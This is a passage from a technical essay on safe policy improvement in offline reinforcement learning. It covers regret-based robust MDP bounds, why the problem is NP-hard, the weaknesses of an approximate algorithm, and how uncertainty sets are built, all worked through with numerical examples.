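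A single untried action is enough to raise the maximum to 2. Using the maximum is reasonable because nothing prevents the nominal policy from visiting poorly known states or taking poorly known actions.

### The regret solution

For π_S, the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement, Petrik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average. Let ē(π) be the sum of u(x) e_π(x) over all states, where u is the occupancy of π in the true model. Their theorem is

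Φ(π_S) ≤ min { Φ(π_B), 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × [ ē(π*) + ē(π_B) ] }

The first entry, Φ(π_B), only restates that π_S is safe, because a policy that does no worse than the baseline cannot fall further short of the optimal policy than the baseline does. The second entry adds that a state with poorly known transitions counts only to the extent that the optimal policy or the baseline spends time there.

Suppose both policies have 5% of their occupancy in states with an error of 0.1, and the analyst knows the transitions everywhere else. Then ē is 0.005 for each policy, and the bound is 180 × 0.01 = 1.8. The nominal policy's bound is still 18, because the largest error is still 0.1.

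When the error is 0.1 everywhere, the order reverses. The regret solution's bound is 180 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 36, twice the nominal policy's bound and above the largest possible loss of 20. The nominal policy's guarantee is weaker, as Petrik and colleagues describe it, only if ē(π*) + ē(π_B) is less than the largest error. The extra factor of 2 comes from comparing P* with arbitrary members of Ξ instead of with the nominal model. The nominal policy is not necessarily the better choice when errors are uniform, because it still has no guarantee against the baseline.

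The baseline's term is usually less of a concern, because the baseline produced the log and its actions are well represented there. The optimal policy, however, may depend on actions that the log hardly contains. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a version of the lemma that makes this explicit by averaging the model's error over the data that the old policy collected, then adding a separate term for how far the evaluated policy diverges from the old one.

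The proof of the theorem starts by adding and subtracting the baseline's true return:

Φ(π_S) = Φ(π_B) − [ρ(π_S, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*)]

The bracket is the improvement that π_S achieves in the true model. Since P* is in Ξ, this is at least the guaranteed improvement:

Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of [ρ(π_S, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

No policy has a larger guaranteed improvement than π_S, and π* is one of the candidates. Putting π* in place of π_S can therefore only make the right side larger:

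Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of [ρ(π*, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

This line has a simple meaning. The regret solution loses no more than the difference between the best policy's true advantage over the baseline and the advantage that the data can guarantee for it. The proof next lets the adversary choose a separate model for each policy:

Φ(π_S) ≤ Φ(π_B) − min over ξ of ρ(π*, ξ) + max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ)

Writing out Φ(π_B) and regrouping gives one term for each policy:

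Φ(π_S) ≤ max over ξ of [ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π*, ξ)] + max over ξ of [ρ(π_B, ξ) − ρ(π_B, P*)]

Each term compares one policy's returns in two members of Ξ, so the lemma applies with its factor of 2, and the theorem follows.

### Can the loss really be that large?

Petrik and colleagues call the bound tight and support this with a single-decision problem. In the true model, the baseline's action returns 1 and the alternative returns 1 + 2ε. In another model in Ξ, both return 1 + ε. The alternative's guaranteed improvement is therefore zero, so keeping the baseline is a solution, and it loses 2ε in the true model. They set ε to the largest change in return that the lemma allows for the optimal policy. The loss then equals the bound, provided that the optimal policy and the baseline have similar weighted errors and that 1 + 2ε does not exceed R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible return.

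The original example doesn't include transition probabilities, but it is easy to find some that work. Again, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1. Each action earns no immediate reward and leads to a permanent state worth either +10 or −10. The error bound is 0.1 for both actions.

| Model | Chance of +10, baseline | Chance of +10, alternative | Baseline's return | Alternative's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
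| Nominal | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Worst for the comparison | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the baseline loses 3.6. The process is in the uncertain state only at the first step, so that state's occupancy is 1 − γ = 0.1 and each policy's weighted error is 0.01. The bound is 180 × 0.02 = 3.6, which equals the loss. The tie in the last row doesn't matter, since even a tiny penalty on the alternative would make the baseline the only solution.

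In this example, the nominal policy picks the alternative and loses nothing. The example also requires the true model to lie at the edge of the error margins for both actions, in the directions that favour the alternative. A loss as large as the bound is possible, but I expect typical losses to be much smaller.

In this example, only one step is uncertain. When every step is uncertain, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute this to the usual proof, which adds the same amount of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can soon exceed 1. They instead track how much the state distributions in the two models overlap. If the L1 error is at most ε in every state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps.

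For rewards between 0 and 1, this limits the change in a policy's value to

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

The new limit doubles when rewards range from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the largest change is then 6.2, compared with 9 under the standard lemma. The new limit is reached exactly in a problem with two states, a good one and a bad one, that the true process never leaves. The process stays in the good state, but the model wrongly moves 5% of the remaining probability to the bad state at each step.

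Putting the sharper lemma into the earlier proofs lowers the nominal policy's bound from 18 to about 12.4. The regret solution's bound falls from 36 to about 19, which is below 20 but not by enough to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's work as evidence that the dependence of such bounds on horizon and error is structurally tight, so that progress must come from the learning objective. This is right for very small errors, where Lobel and Parr show that no linear bound can improve on the old one. For larger errors, their lemma gives tighter bounds, which is evidence against the claim.

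### Why different methods share a bound

The earlier 2015 theorems look stronger. For the reward-adjusted, robust and augmented methods, Chow and colleagues prove

Φ(π) ≤ min { Φ(π_B), 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × ē(π*) }

The bound has no error term for the baseline because the baseline's true return is assumed to be known, so the proof doesn't depend on errors in the baseline's transitions. In the example with 5% occupancy, the bound is 0.9 instead of 1.8. The fourth method doesn't use the known return, and its bound has both terms. The regret solution also gets the smaller bound if the error is zero for every action the baseline takes.

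An analyst cannot calculate any of these bounds from the data, because the optimal policy, its occupancy and the baseline's own loss all depend on P*. In their appendix, Chow and colleagues give an alternative bound for the reward-adjusted method that removes some of this dependence. They replace ē(π*) with the largest weighted error of any policy in the nominal model, and add a term for any inaccuracy in solving the adjusted MDP. The analyst can find this largest error by solving the nominal model with e as the reward. However, one state with poorly known transitions can make the bound useless if some policy can reach it and stay there, even if no sensible policy would.

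In their 2016 paper, Petrik and colleagues treat the baseline's return as uncertain for every method, and the bounds for all the safe methods include an error term for the baseline. They prove the same bound for the regret solution, the accept-or-reject test and the reward-adjusted MDP. The theorems alone give no reason to prefer the regret solution, which is the hardest of the three to compute.

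The accept-or-reject test can lose arbitrarily more than the regret solution, but their bounds are the same because the proof for the regret solution splits the joint worst case into two separate ones. Shared uncertainty then no longer cancels. In the earlier example with a shared gamble of ±10, the bound on the regret solution's loss is 0 before the split and 20 after it. The baseline's own loss then caps the bound at 1. The accept-or-reject test loses that 1 because it keeps the baseline, while the regret solution loses nothing.

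## Can the problem be solved?

Petrik and colleagues prove that computing the regret solution is NP-hard in general. They also identify a special case that standard methods can solve, and they build an approximate algorithm on it.

### The best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary robust MDP with an (x, a)-rectangular uncertainty set always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Petrik and colleagues use a small example to show that this is no longer true when the objective is improvement over a baseline. In the company's terms, suppose it can send each customer either a catalogue or a discount. The discount always earns 2. The catalogue earns 1 if the customer doesn't reply. If the customer replies, it earns a total of 2 with the baseline's follow-up and 3 with a better one. The baseline sends the catalogue, and the only unknown is the reply rate, which could be anything from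 0 to 1.

| Policy | Return if all reply | Return if none reply | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Catalogue, better follow-up | 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Discount | 2 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Coin toss between these two | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Neither choice alone guarantees any improvement, but an even mix guarantees an improvement of 0.5. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor bounds what a company can lose by considering only deterministic policies.

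The coin toss works as a hedge. If the company sends the catalogue with probability p and the reply rate is q, the improvement is

1 − p + q(2p − 1)

At p = 0.5, the reply rate cancels out of the comparison with the baseline. A reply adds 2 to the catalogue's return with the better follow-up and 1 under the baseline, so sending the catalogue half as often makes both policies' returns depend equally on the reply rate. Randomising does not improve the ordinary worst-case return, which is 2 − p and is therefore highest when the company always sends the discount.

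Grand-Clément (2026) observes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which could be difficult to explain to people who choose medical treatments. Randomisation would probably be easier to accept in marketing, where a department can split its customers into two random halves.

### Why the worst model is hard to find

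To evaluate a given policy π, the analyst has to find the model ξ that minimises ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ). Petrik and colleagues prove that even evaluating a single policy in this way is NP-hard, although the uncertainty set is rectangular.

In an ordinary robust MDP, the adversary ranks the next states by value and moves probability to the worst ones. It doesn't matter how often the policy visits the current state, because the number of visits multiplies every next state's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The difference between two returns behaves differently. Where both policies take the same action in state x, moving probability to a next state x′ changes the difference at a rate proportional to

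n_π(x) v_π(x′) − n_B(x) v_B(x′)

Here n_π(x) and n_B(x) are the discounted numbers of visits to x under the two policies, and v_π and v_B are their value functions. The ranking now depends on which policy visits x more often, and that depends on the transitions in other states. In the earlier example with a half-shared gamble, the adversary let the gamble win because the baseline reached it twice as often as the new policy. If an earlier transition changed so that the new policy reached the gamble more often than the baseline, the adversary would make it lose. Under rectangularity, the adversary can still choose freely in each state, but its best choice in one state now depends on its choices in others.

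The hardness proof uses this dependence to encode Boolean satisfiability, a standard hard puzzle. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which offers several alternatives. The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. The paper's example is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)

which any assignment with b true will solve. No known method solves all such puzzles quickly, and a fast one would prove that P = NP.

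The adversary's choices of transitions encode a proposed solution. Each occurrence of a variable in a clause gets two uncertain states, a true slot and a false slot. The adversary puts a 1 or a 0 in each slot by choosing which state comes next. A 1 in the true slot and a 0 in the false slot record that the variable is true, and the reverse records that it is false. The process has no memory, so it needs two slots for its current state to show which value is being examined.

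Under the new policy, the process goes through the puzzle clause by clause. It passes a clause if the slots at one of the clause's alternatives record the value that makes that alternative true. It ends with a return of −1 if it passes every clause and 0 otherwise.

Under the baseline, the process goes through the puzzle's variables one at a time, and the adversary chooses a true or false route for each. The true route visits all of that variable's true slots and continues only if each contains a 1. The false route does the same with the false slots. The return is +1 if the process gets through every variable and 0 otherwise.

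The adversary tries to make the new policy's return low and the baseline's high, so the new policy's return minus the baseline's can be no lower than −1 − 1 = −2. (The printed proof swaps the two signs at this step.) A baseline return of +1 means that each variable has one value that all its slots allow, and a new-policy return of −1 means that the recorded values make every clause true. Both can happen together only if the puzzle has a solution, and the adversary can use any solution to fill the slots.

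The two-clause puzzle "a and not a" has no solution. To pass both clauses, the new policy needs slots that record a as true in the first clause and false in the second. The baseline's true route then fails at the second clause, and its false route fails at the first. The lowest possible difference is −1, as it is for every puzzle without a solution. In this undiscounted version, an approximate answer with an error below 0.5 would therefore be enough to tell whether a puzzle has a solution.

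The printed construction needs one repair because it gives the two policies different actions in every state. With an (x, a)-rectangular set, the adversary could then fill the slots one way for the new policy and another way for the baseline, and so always reach −2. To prevent this, both policies should take the same action at the slots, where the transitions are uncertain, and different actions only at added junctions between slots, where the transitions are known.

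Choosing the policy is no easier than evaluating it. Petrik and colleagues make every step along the baseline's routes cost 3, which is more than any policy could win back by using them. The best policy therefore avoids these routes, and its guaranteed improvement again depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. (All the baseline's routes must have the same length, or the adversary could save the baseline money by making it fail early.)

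Small problems may still be solvable even though the general problem is NP-hard. The voucher problem has only one uncertain number, the return rate, so the analyst could try every value between 0.15 and 0.65.

### When the baseline's transitions are known

The problem becomes easy if the analyst knows the transitions exactly for every action the baseline takes, so that e(x, π_B(x)) = 0 in every state. The baseline's return is then the same number in every model of Ξ. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so

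arg max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ] = arg max over π of min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ)

The right side is an ordinary robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The voucher problem is such a case.

This condition is stronger than necessary. The baseline's return depends only on the states the baseline can reach, so the errors need to be zero only in those states. The analyst can keep a realistic error margin in every other state, and the problem is still an ordinary robust MDP.

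### An approximation without a guarantee

Petrik and colleagues' approximate method, which they call Algorithm 1, acts as if the easy case always held. It builds a new error function ẽ:

ẽ(x, a) = 0 if a = π_B(x), and ẽ(x, a) = e(x, a) otherwise

It then solves the robust MDP with these margins. This takes about as much computation as finding the robust policy for the accept-or-reject test, and the method did well in experiments when samples were scarce.

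They give two reasons for ignoring errors in the baseline's estimated transitions. First, the baseline usually produced the data, so the estimates for its actions should be good. Second, errors in transitions that the new policy shares with the baseline often affect both alike, so they have little effect on the difference in return. In the two-step gamble, for instance, Algorithm 1 picks the better first action.

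However, the safety theorem no longer covers Algorithm 1's result, because the proof that π_S is safe requires P* to be in the uncertainty set. Algorithm 1 shrinks this set to the models that match the estimates exactly for every baseline action, so the smaller set contains P* only if those estimates are perfect. The adversary also has fewer models to choose from, so the improvement that Algorithm 1 calculates for a policy is at least as large as the policy's guaranteed improvement and may be much larger.

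We can easily construct an example in which this does harm, though Petrik and colleagues don't give one. Suppose the baseline ends the process at once with a return of 0. Another action leads to a state that the baseline never visits, where the only action wins 1 with an estimated probability of 0.6 and otherwise loses 1. The error bound there is e = 0.4, and we ignore discounting.

| | Chance of winning | Return of leaving the baseline |
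|---|---|---|
| Estimate, used by Algorithm 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Worst model in Ξ | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The exact objective keeps the baseline because the alternative's guaranteed improvement is −0.2, but Algorithm 1 switches to the alternative. A policy assigns an action to every state, including states it never visits, so the only action in the unvisited state counts as the baseline's. The algorithm therefore sets that action's error to zero and calculates a gain of 0.2. If the true chance of winning is 0.4, the company loses an average of 0.2 with stakes of 1, or 200 with stakes of 1,000, even though its error function was correct.

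Neither of the two reasons for ignoring the errors applies here. The baseline never visits the state, so it produced no data there, and the uncertainty affects only the new policy.

The simulation lemma gives a limit on such losses. Take the true model and replace the transitions for the baseline's actions with their estimates. The result lies in Algorithm 1's smaller set, so in that model its output π̃ does at least as well as the baseline. Switching back to P* changes each policy's return by at most the amount in the lemma. With e_B(x) for the error bound of the baseline's action in state x, the true loss against the baseline is therefore at most

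γR_max/(1 − γ)² × [ Σ u_π̃(x) π̃(π_B(x)|x) e_B(x) + Σ u_B(x) e_B(x) ]

where u_π̃ and u_B are the two policies' occupancies in the true model. The baseline's sum is small if its log is long, because the baseline spends most of its time in states with many records. The danger is in the sum for π̃, which is large when the new policy moves into states the baseline rarely visits and takes the baseline's action there.

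A simple change would remove the failure in the example. The algorithm would set the error to zero only in states that the baseline can reach, and keep the original margin everywhere else. The problem would remain an ordinary robust MDP, for the reason given above. The changed algorithm would still have no full guarantee, because the baseline may reach some states too rarely to give good estimates. But I see no good reason to treat a state without any baseline data as perfectly known.

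Algorithm 1 can also miss the benefit of randomising, because the problem it solves always has a deterministic solution. If the estimated reply rate in the catalogue example is 0.5, two policies appear to improve on the baseline by 0.5: sending the catalogue with the better follow-up, and sending the discount. The algorithm may return either one, but each has a guaranteed improvement of zero.

### Two linked copies

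Petrik and colleagues left two tasks for later work: finding approximations with tighter guarantees and finding uncertainty sets for which the problem is tractable. No published solver seems to optimize this objective directly. The regret Bellman equation of Rigter and colleagues uses regret against the best policy rather than the baseline. Most of the relevant later work is about maximizing the ordinary worst-case return over nonrectangular uncertainty sets. A short construction shows that some of it applies here exactly.

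Make two copies of the process and let a customer start in either with probability 0.5. In one copy, the new policy chooses the actions and the rewards are as usual. In the other, the baseline chooses the actions and every reward has its sign reversed. The adversary must use the same transition probabilities in both copies. The return of the doubled process is

½ [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

The policy with the best worst-case return in the doubled process is therefore the one with the largest guaranteed improvement. The doubled process is an ordinary robust MDP with twice as many states. Its uncertainty set is convex but not rectangular, because the adversary's choices in one copy restrict its choices in the other. Any algorithm that works for all convex uncertainty sets can be used directly. A hardness result for non-rectangular sets doesn't necessarily apply, because the doubled process is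 a special case.

Removing the link between the copies in this construction recovers the accept-or-reject test. The set becomes rectangular, and the adversary can choose one model for the new policy and another for the baseline, as it does in the test. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that ordinary robust value iteration likewise always replaces a non-rectangular set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so its policies are too conservative.

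Another reason to study non-rectangular sets is statistical. Li and colleagues note that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for the transition probabilities are ellipsoids that link the errors in different states. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a set in which all states share one error budget. A company that wants to make full use of a short log would prefer such sets, but they make finding the worst model hard even without a baseline.

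### Searching for the worst model

Li and colleagues offer two ways to find the worst model for a fixed policy. One is a search with random noise. At each step, the search changes the transition probabilities slightly in the direction that most worsens the policy's performance, adds noise, and moves the result back into the uncertainty set if necessary. The noise helps the search escape models that are worse than their neighbours but not the worst overall. Li and colleagues prove that the search comes within any chosen distance of the worst case on average.

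This result applies directly to the doubled process, but the number of steps in the proof grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. The website problem has 144 state-action pairs and 36 possible next states, so it can have 144 × 35 = 5,040 uncertain parameters, and the guarantee is useful only for much smaller problems.

The faster method uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It replaces the return with a linear approximation, finds the worst model for that approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. After on the order of 1/ε² steps, the error is at most

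δ_d (2ε + δ_P)

The term δ_P measures how far the uncertainty set is from being rectangular and is zero for a rectangular set. The factor δ_d is the largest ratio between a state's occupancies in two models. In the doubled process, δ_P is zero if the policies never share an uncertain transition. It tends to be large if they share many, so the error bound is weakest in the cases where the regret objective could help most.

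This theorem applies only by analogy for now, because it assumes that the process can get from any state to any other, and here it cannot move between the two copies. The assumption seems to be there to ensure that every state gets some visits, so the proof could perhaps be adapted.

Both methods can make a policy look safer than it is. If the search stops at a bad model that isn't the worst one, the analyst will overestimate the guaranteed improvement. She would have to subtract the error bound before promising the manager any improvement.

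The problem may be easier for some non-rectangular sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) claims that the general hardness result does not apply to sets bounded in an Lp norm, and gives algorithms for evaluating a policy against them. This is encouraging, but the doubled process doesn't obviously belong to this class, because it has a separate L1 margin for each state-action pair and a link between its copies.

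### Searching for the best policy

Even with a perfect method for finding the worst model, we would still have to choose a policy. Li and colleagues alternate between searching for a bad model and slightly improving the policy. They claim that this comes within ε of the best policy after on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. As *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes, gradient methods of this kind evaluate policies as a subroutine, so every round still involves the difficulty of finding the worst model.

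The claim relies on a property called gradient dominance, which implies that if no small change improves a policy, no large change does either. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that this property does not hold for general uncertainty sets. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and only two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. Yet every small change to the first policy raises its worst-case cost, so a method that takes small steps stays near it.

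They identify errors in two earlier proofs, including one by Kitamura. The counterexample does not directly refute Li and colleagues' theorem, because their search for the worst model assumes a convex set, and the counterexample uses a set of two separate models, which isn't convex. But their proof depends on the same kind of property, and I wouldn't rely on the 1/ε⁴ claim until someone has checked it against the new results.

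Kitamura and colleagues also prove that with a finite list of models, it is NP-hard even to find a nearly optimal policy. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total costs lie between 0 and 10, and finding a policy within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Evaluating a policy is easy because the analyst can check it against every model on the list, so the difficulty is entirely in choosing the policy.

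This result applies to guaranteed improvement over a finite list of models, because if the baseline ends the process at once with a known return, guaranteed improvement is the ordinary worst-case return minus a constant. An analyst who replaces Ξ with a sample of complete models, as Ahmed and colleagues did for regret against the best policy, therefore faces a hard problem. The result doesn't apply to Ξ itself, because with L1 margins such a baseline falls under the easy case.

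Gradient methods work if the process has some chance of starting in every state and either each policy has a unique worst-case model or one of the worst-case models is the worst for every state and action at once. The even mix in the catalogue example violates both of these last two conditions. Every reply rate gives the same improvement of 0.5, so there is no unique worst model. A low reply rate is worst in the new policy's copy and a high one is worst in the baseline's copy, so no single model is worst in both. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a gradient method would still find the even mix.

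Penalising the adversary for moving away from the nominal model can make the worst model unique. Kitamura and colleagues show that a large enough penalty does this for any convex set, rectangular or not. The doubled process qualifies, so a company could use this method today. But the penalty weakens the adversary, so a policy that looks safe against it may have a negative guaranteed improvement. The analyst would have to subtract the largest possible penalty from the result, and a penalty large enough to help the search could easily exceed the improvement.

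Finally, the best policy may not be stationary. Petrik and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state, but Grand-Clément shows that memory can help when the uncertainty set isn't rectangular. In his example, the process alternates between a choice and a result worth either 1 or 0. The first action always leads to the 1 in one model, and the second action does in the other. With γ = 0.8, the best stationary policy tosses a coin at every choice and has a worst-case return of 1.11. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, then uses the result of that choice to identify the better action, gets 1.82.

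The advantage disappears if the set also includes the models in between, because the adversary can choose one in which both actions succeed half the time. L1 margins include these intermediate models. Nobody seems to have settled whether memory can ever increase the guaranteed improvement over a baseline under L1 margins.

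## How does uncertainty that differs between states change the method's caution?

A log rarely covers every state equally well. The company may have thousands of records of active customers but only a few of customers who lapsed, came back and lapsed again, so the error function e(x, a) is small in some states and large in others. Petrik and colleagues designed the regret objective for this situation. As in the example of North and South, optimizing it can change the policy where the estimates are good and keep the baseline where they are bad.

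### Good estimates for one group, bad ones for another

Suppose half of the company's customers start in group A and half in group B. Each customer gets a single action, and the data allow these returns:

| Group | Baseline's action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 ± 0.2 |
| B | 0 ± 1 | 1 ± 3 |

The adversary can choose a value from each range separately. The nominal model uses the midpoints, so the nominal policy takes the new action in both groups.

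In the accept-or-reject test, the nominal policy's worst case is 0.8 in A and −2 in B, an average of −0.6. The baseline's best case is 0 in A and 1 in B, an average of 0.5. The policy rightly fails the test because it could turn out 1.1 worse than the baseline.

Solving the robust MDP instead gives a more sensible candidate. The new action's worst case is better than the baseline's in A (0.8 against 0) but worse in B (−2 against −1), so the robust policy changes only A. Its worst-case return is (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1. The test rejects this policy too, because −0.1 is below the baseline's best case of 0.5, even though the policy is better than the baseline in every possible model. The range of ±1 in B lowers the candidate's worst case by 0.5 and raises the baseline's best case by 0.5, which together outweigh the guaranteed gain of 0.4. The policy would pass only if the baseline's range in B were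 narrower than ±0.4.

Under the regret objective, the range in B cancels as long as both policies act the same way there. Changing only A guarantees an improvement of (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4. Changing B as well would lower the guarantee to (0.8 − 3)/2 = −1.1, so the solution changes only A. Algorithm 1, which treats the baseline's transitions as exact, picks the same policy here.

The regret objective can do this only with the separate error margins. If the analyst has only one figure for the accuracy of her model, to be safe she has to use the largest radius, 3, for both new actions. The new action in A could then return −2, and the solution is to keep the baseline everywhere.

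| Rule | Groups changed by the candidate | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the nominal policy | A and B | −0.6 against 0.5 | Keep the baseline |
| Test the robust policy | A | −0.1 against 0.5 | Keep the baseline |
| Regret objective | A | Guaranteed improvement of 0.4 | Change A |
| Regret objective with radius 3 for both new actions | None | Guaranteed improvement of 0 | Keep the baseline |

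### When two policies reach the same state at different rates

In this example, half the customers are in group B whatever the company does in A. Usually, though, an action in one state also affects how many customers reach another. Uncertainty can then matter even in a state where both policies act alike, as it did in the half-shared gamble. An identity for the difference between two returns shows why.

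Fix one model ξ. Let r_π and P_π be the new policy's rewards and transition matrix in that model, and v_π and v_B the value functions of the new policy and the baseline. Start from v_π = r_π + γP_πv_π, subtract v_B from both sides, then add and subtract γP_πv_B on the right:

v_π − v_B = γP_π(v_π − v_B) + [ r_π + γP_πv_B − v_B ]

The simulation lemma uses the same algebra to compare one policy in two models. Here it compares two policies in one model. Solving for the difference and averaging over starting states gives the performance-difference identity:

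ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ u_π(x) A(x)

where u_π(x) is the new policy's occupancy of state x and

A(x) = r_π(x) + γ Σ P_π(x′|x) v_B(x′) − v_B(x)

The advantage A(x) is the gain from following the new policy for one step in state x and the baseline from then on. Where both policies take the same action, the advantage is zero in every model, so the state adds nothing to the sum directly. But its uncertain transitions still affect v_B, and through it the advantage in earlier states.

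Suppose the baseline's action in A sends a customer to a third state, C, half of the time. The new action earns 1 more but sends the customer to C 90% of the time. Both policies do the same thing in C, which is worth some amount c between −3 and +3, and the process otherwise ends. Without discounting, the advantage of the new action is

1 + (0.9 − 0.5)c

which could be as low as −0.2. The regret objective therefore keeps the baseline, even though the only uncertain state is one where the policies agree. If the new action led to C half of the time, like the baseline's, c would cancel and the guaranteed improvement would be 1. With this range for c, the new action is worth taking only if the two probabilities of reaching C differ by less than a third. It doesn't matter which is larger, because the adversary can make C either very bad or very good.

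This limits one argument for Algorithm 1, that errors in shared transitions affect both policies equally. They do so only to the extent that both policies reach those transitions equally often. Algorithm 1 would fix c at its estimate of 0 and take the new action for an apparent gain of 1.

### Where the error margins come from

The loss bounds use an error function that depends on the number of records. Petrik and colleagues derive this function from a 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues, and the derivation shows why the margins are so wide.

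The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of next states. With |X| next states, there are 2^|X| such sets. For a single set, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the recorded frequency exceeds the true probability by ε/2 or more. With N records, this chance is at most exp(−Nε²/2). Adding up the chances for all the sets except the empty set and the full set, which never differ, gives

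Pr( ‖P̂(·|x, a) − P*(·|x, a)‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|X| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

The margins have to hold for all |X||A| state-action pairs at once, so each pair gets an equal share of the permitted error probability, δ/(|X||A|). Rounding 2^|X| − 2 up to 2^|X|, setting the bound equal to this share and solving for ε gives the formula used earlier:

e(x, a) = √( (2/N) × ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) )

For the website grid, with 36 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 32.9. The sets of next states account for 25.0 of this, the number of pairs for 5.0 and the confidence level for 3.0. Going from 95% to 99% confidence widens the margins by 2.4%, while enlarging the state space can widen them much more. A pair's margin is 0.81 with 100 records and above 2 with fewer than 17, at which point the records are no more useful than having no data for that pair.

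Petrik and Russell (2019) note in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the total data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The number of records needed for each state-action pair grows in proportion to the number of states, and there are also more pairs.

### Tighter uncertainty sets

Much of this width is unnecessary. The formula covers errors in every set of next states, for every policy and every value function, but the analyst needs protection only for the value function that her robust MDP produces.

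To measure the waste, Petrik and Russell suppose the analyst knows in advance how the next states rank by value. The adversary moves probability from the best states to the worst, so only the total probability of the best state, the best two, the best three and so on would matter. There are |X| such totals instead of 2^|X| sets. For the grid, the logarithm drops from 32.9 to 11.5, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 2,310 records instead of about 6,600.

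**Bayesian sets.** Their first practical method starts from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updates it with the data. It draws many samples from the posterior, measures each sample's L1 distance from the posterior mean, and picks the smallest margin that covers all but a share δ/(|X||A|) of the samples. Any prior works if a computer can sample from the posterior.

The ten voucher records show how much this can help. For this pair alone, the general formula gives a margin of 0.94 at 95% confidence, which allows a return rate of zero. With a prior that treats every return rate as equally likely, a symmetric Bayesian set has a lower limit of about 0.155. Since only a low return rate would hurt the voucher policy, the analyst can also put the whole 5% error probability on the low side, which raises the limit to 0.20. This is still slightly too low, because vouchers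 need a return rate above 0.25 to pay off. The posterior probability that they lose money is about 11%.

The improvement depends on the prior. Suppose the analyst has seen many failed promotions and uses a prior equivalent to twenty earlier records, three of them returns. The posterior mean is then 7/30, or 0.23, so vouchers look like a bad idea even on average. A Bayesian guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for someone who believes the prior, whereas the general formula doesn't require one.

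Petrik and Russell's second method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), extends the one-sided calculation to many next states. For a given value function and state-action pair, it finds a level that the true expected next value exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(|X||A|). The uncertainty set doesn't have to include the true distribution, as long as it includes one whose expected next value is no higher than that level.

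But the value function depends on the sets, so RSVF starts with a guess at the value function, builds small sets that are safe for it, solves the robust MDP and checks whether the sets are also safe for the new value function. If they aren't, it adds the new function to its list and builds sets that are safe for every function on the list. The procedure may never stop, in which case the analyst can use the ordinary Bayesian sets for any pairs that still fail the check.

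Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a problem with one uncertain transition to five states worth 1 to 5, using 200 generated datasets of each size and a 95% confidence level. The return guarantees from the general formula and from the Bayesian sets were never too high. Those from RSVF were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. RSVF also gave the tightest guarantees of the three in RiverSwim, a small standard benchmark, and in a model of controlling a growing animal population. In these two problems, however, no robust method gave a guarantee that was too high, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

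RSVF guarantees a lower bound on one policy's return, but the regret objective compares a policy with a baseline and so needs a lower bound on the difference between their returns. The proof that the regret solution is safe relies on P* being in Ξ, a requirement that RSVF drops. An analyst can still use RSVF if she knows the baseline's return exactly, because the difference is then the new policy's return minus a constant. Otherwise she needs a separate upper bound on the baseline's return, which brings back the problem of the accept-or-reject test.

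**Weighted margins.** Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, keep the true model inside the uncertainty set but change the set's shape. They look for the policy with the highest return they can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, a goal they call the percentile criterion. They prove that the robust MDP's guarantee falls short of the best possible one by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the set's largest span. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected value an action can have within the set. A set can be large in directions that don't affect the value and still have a small span.

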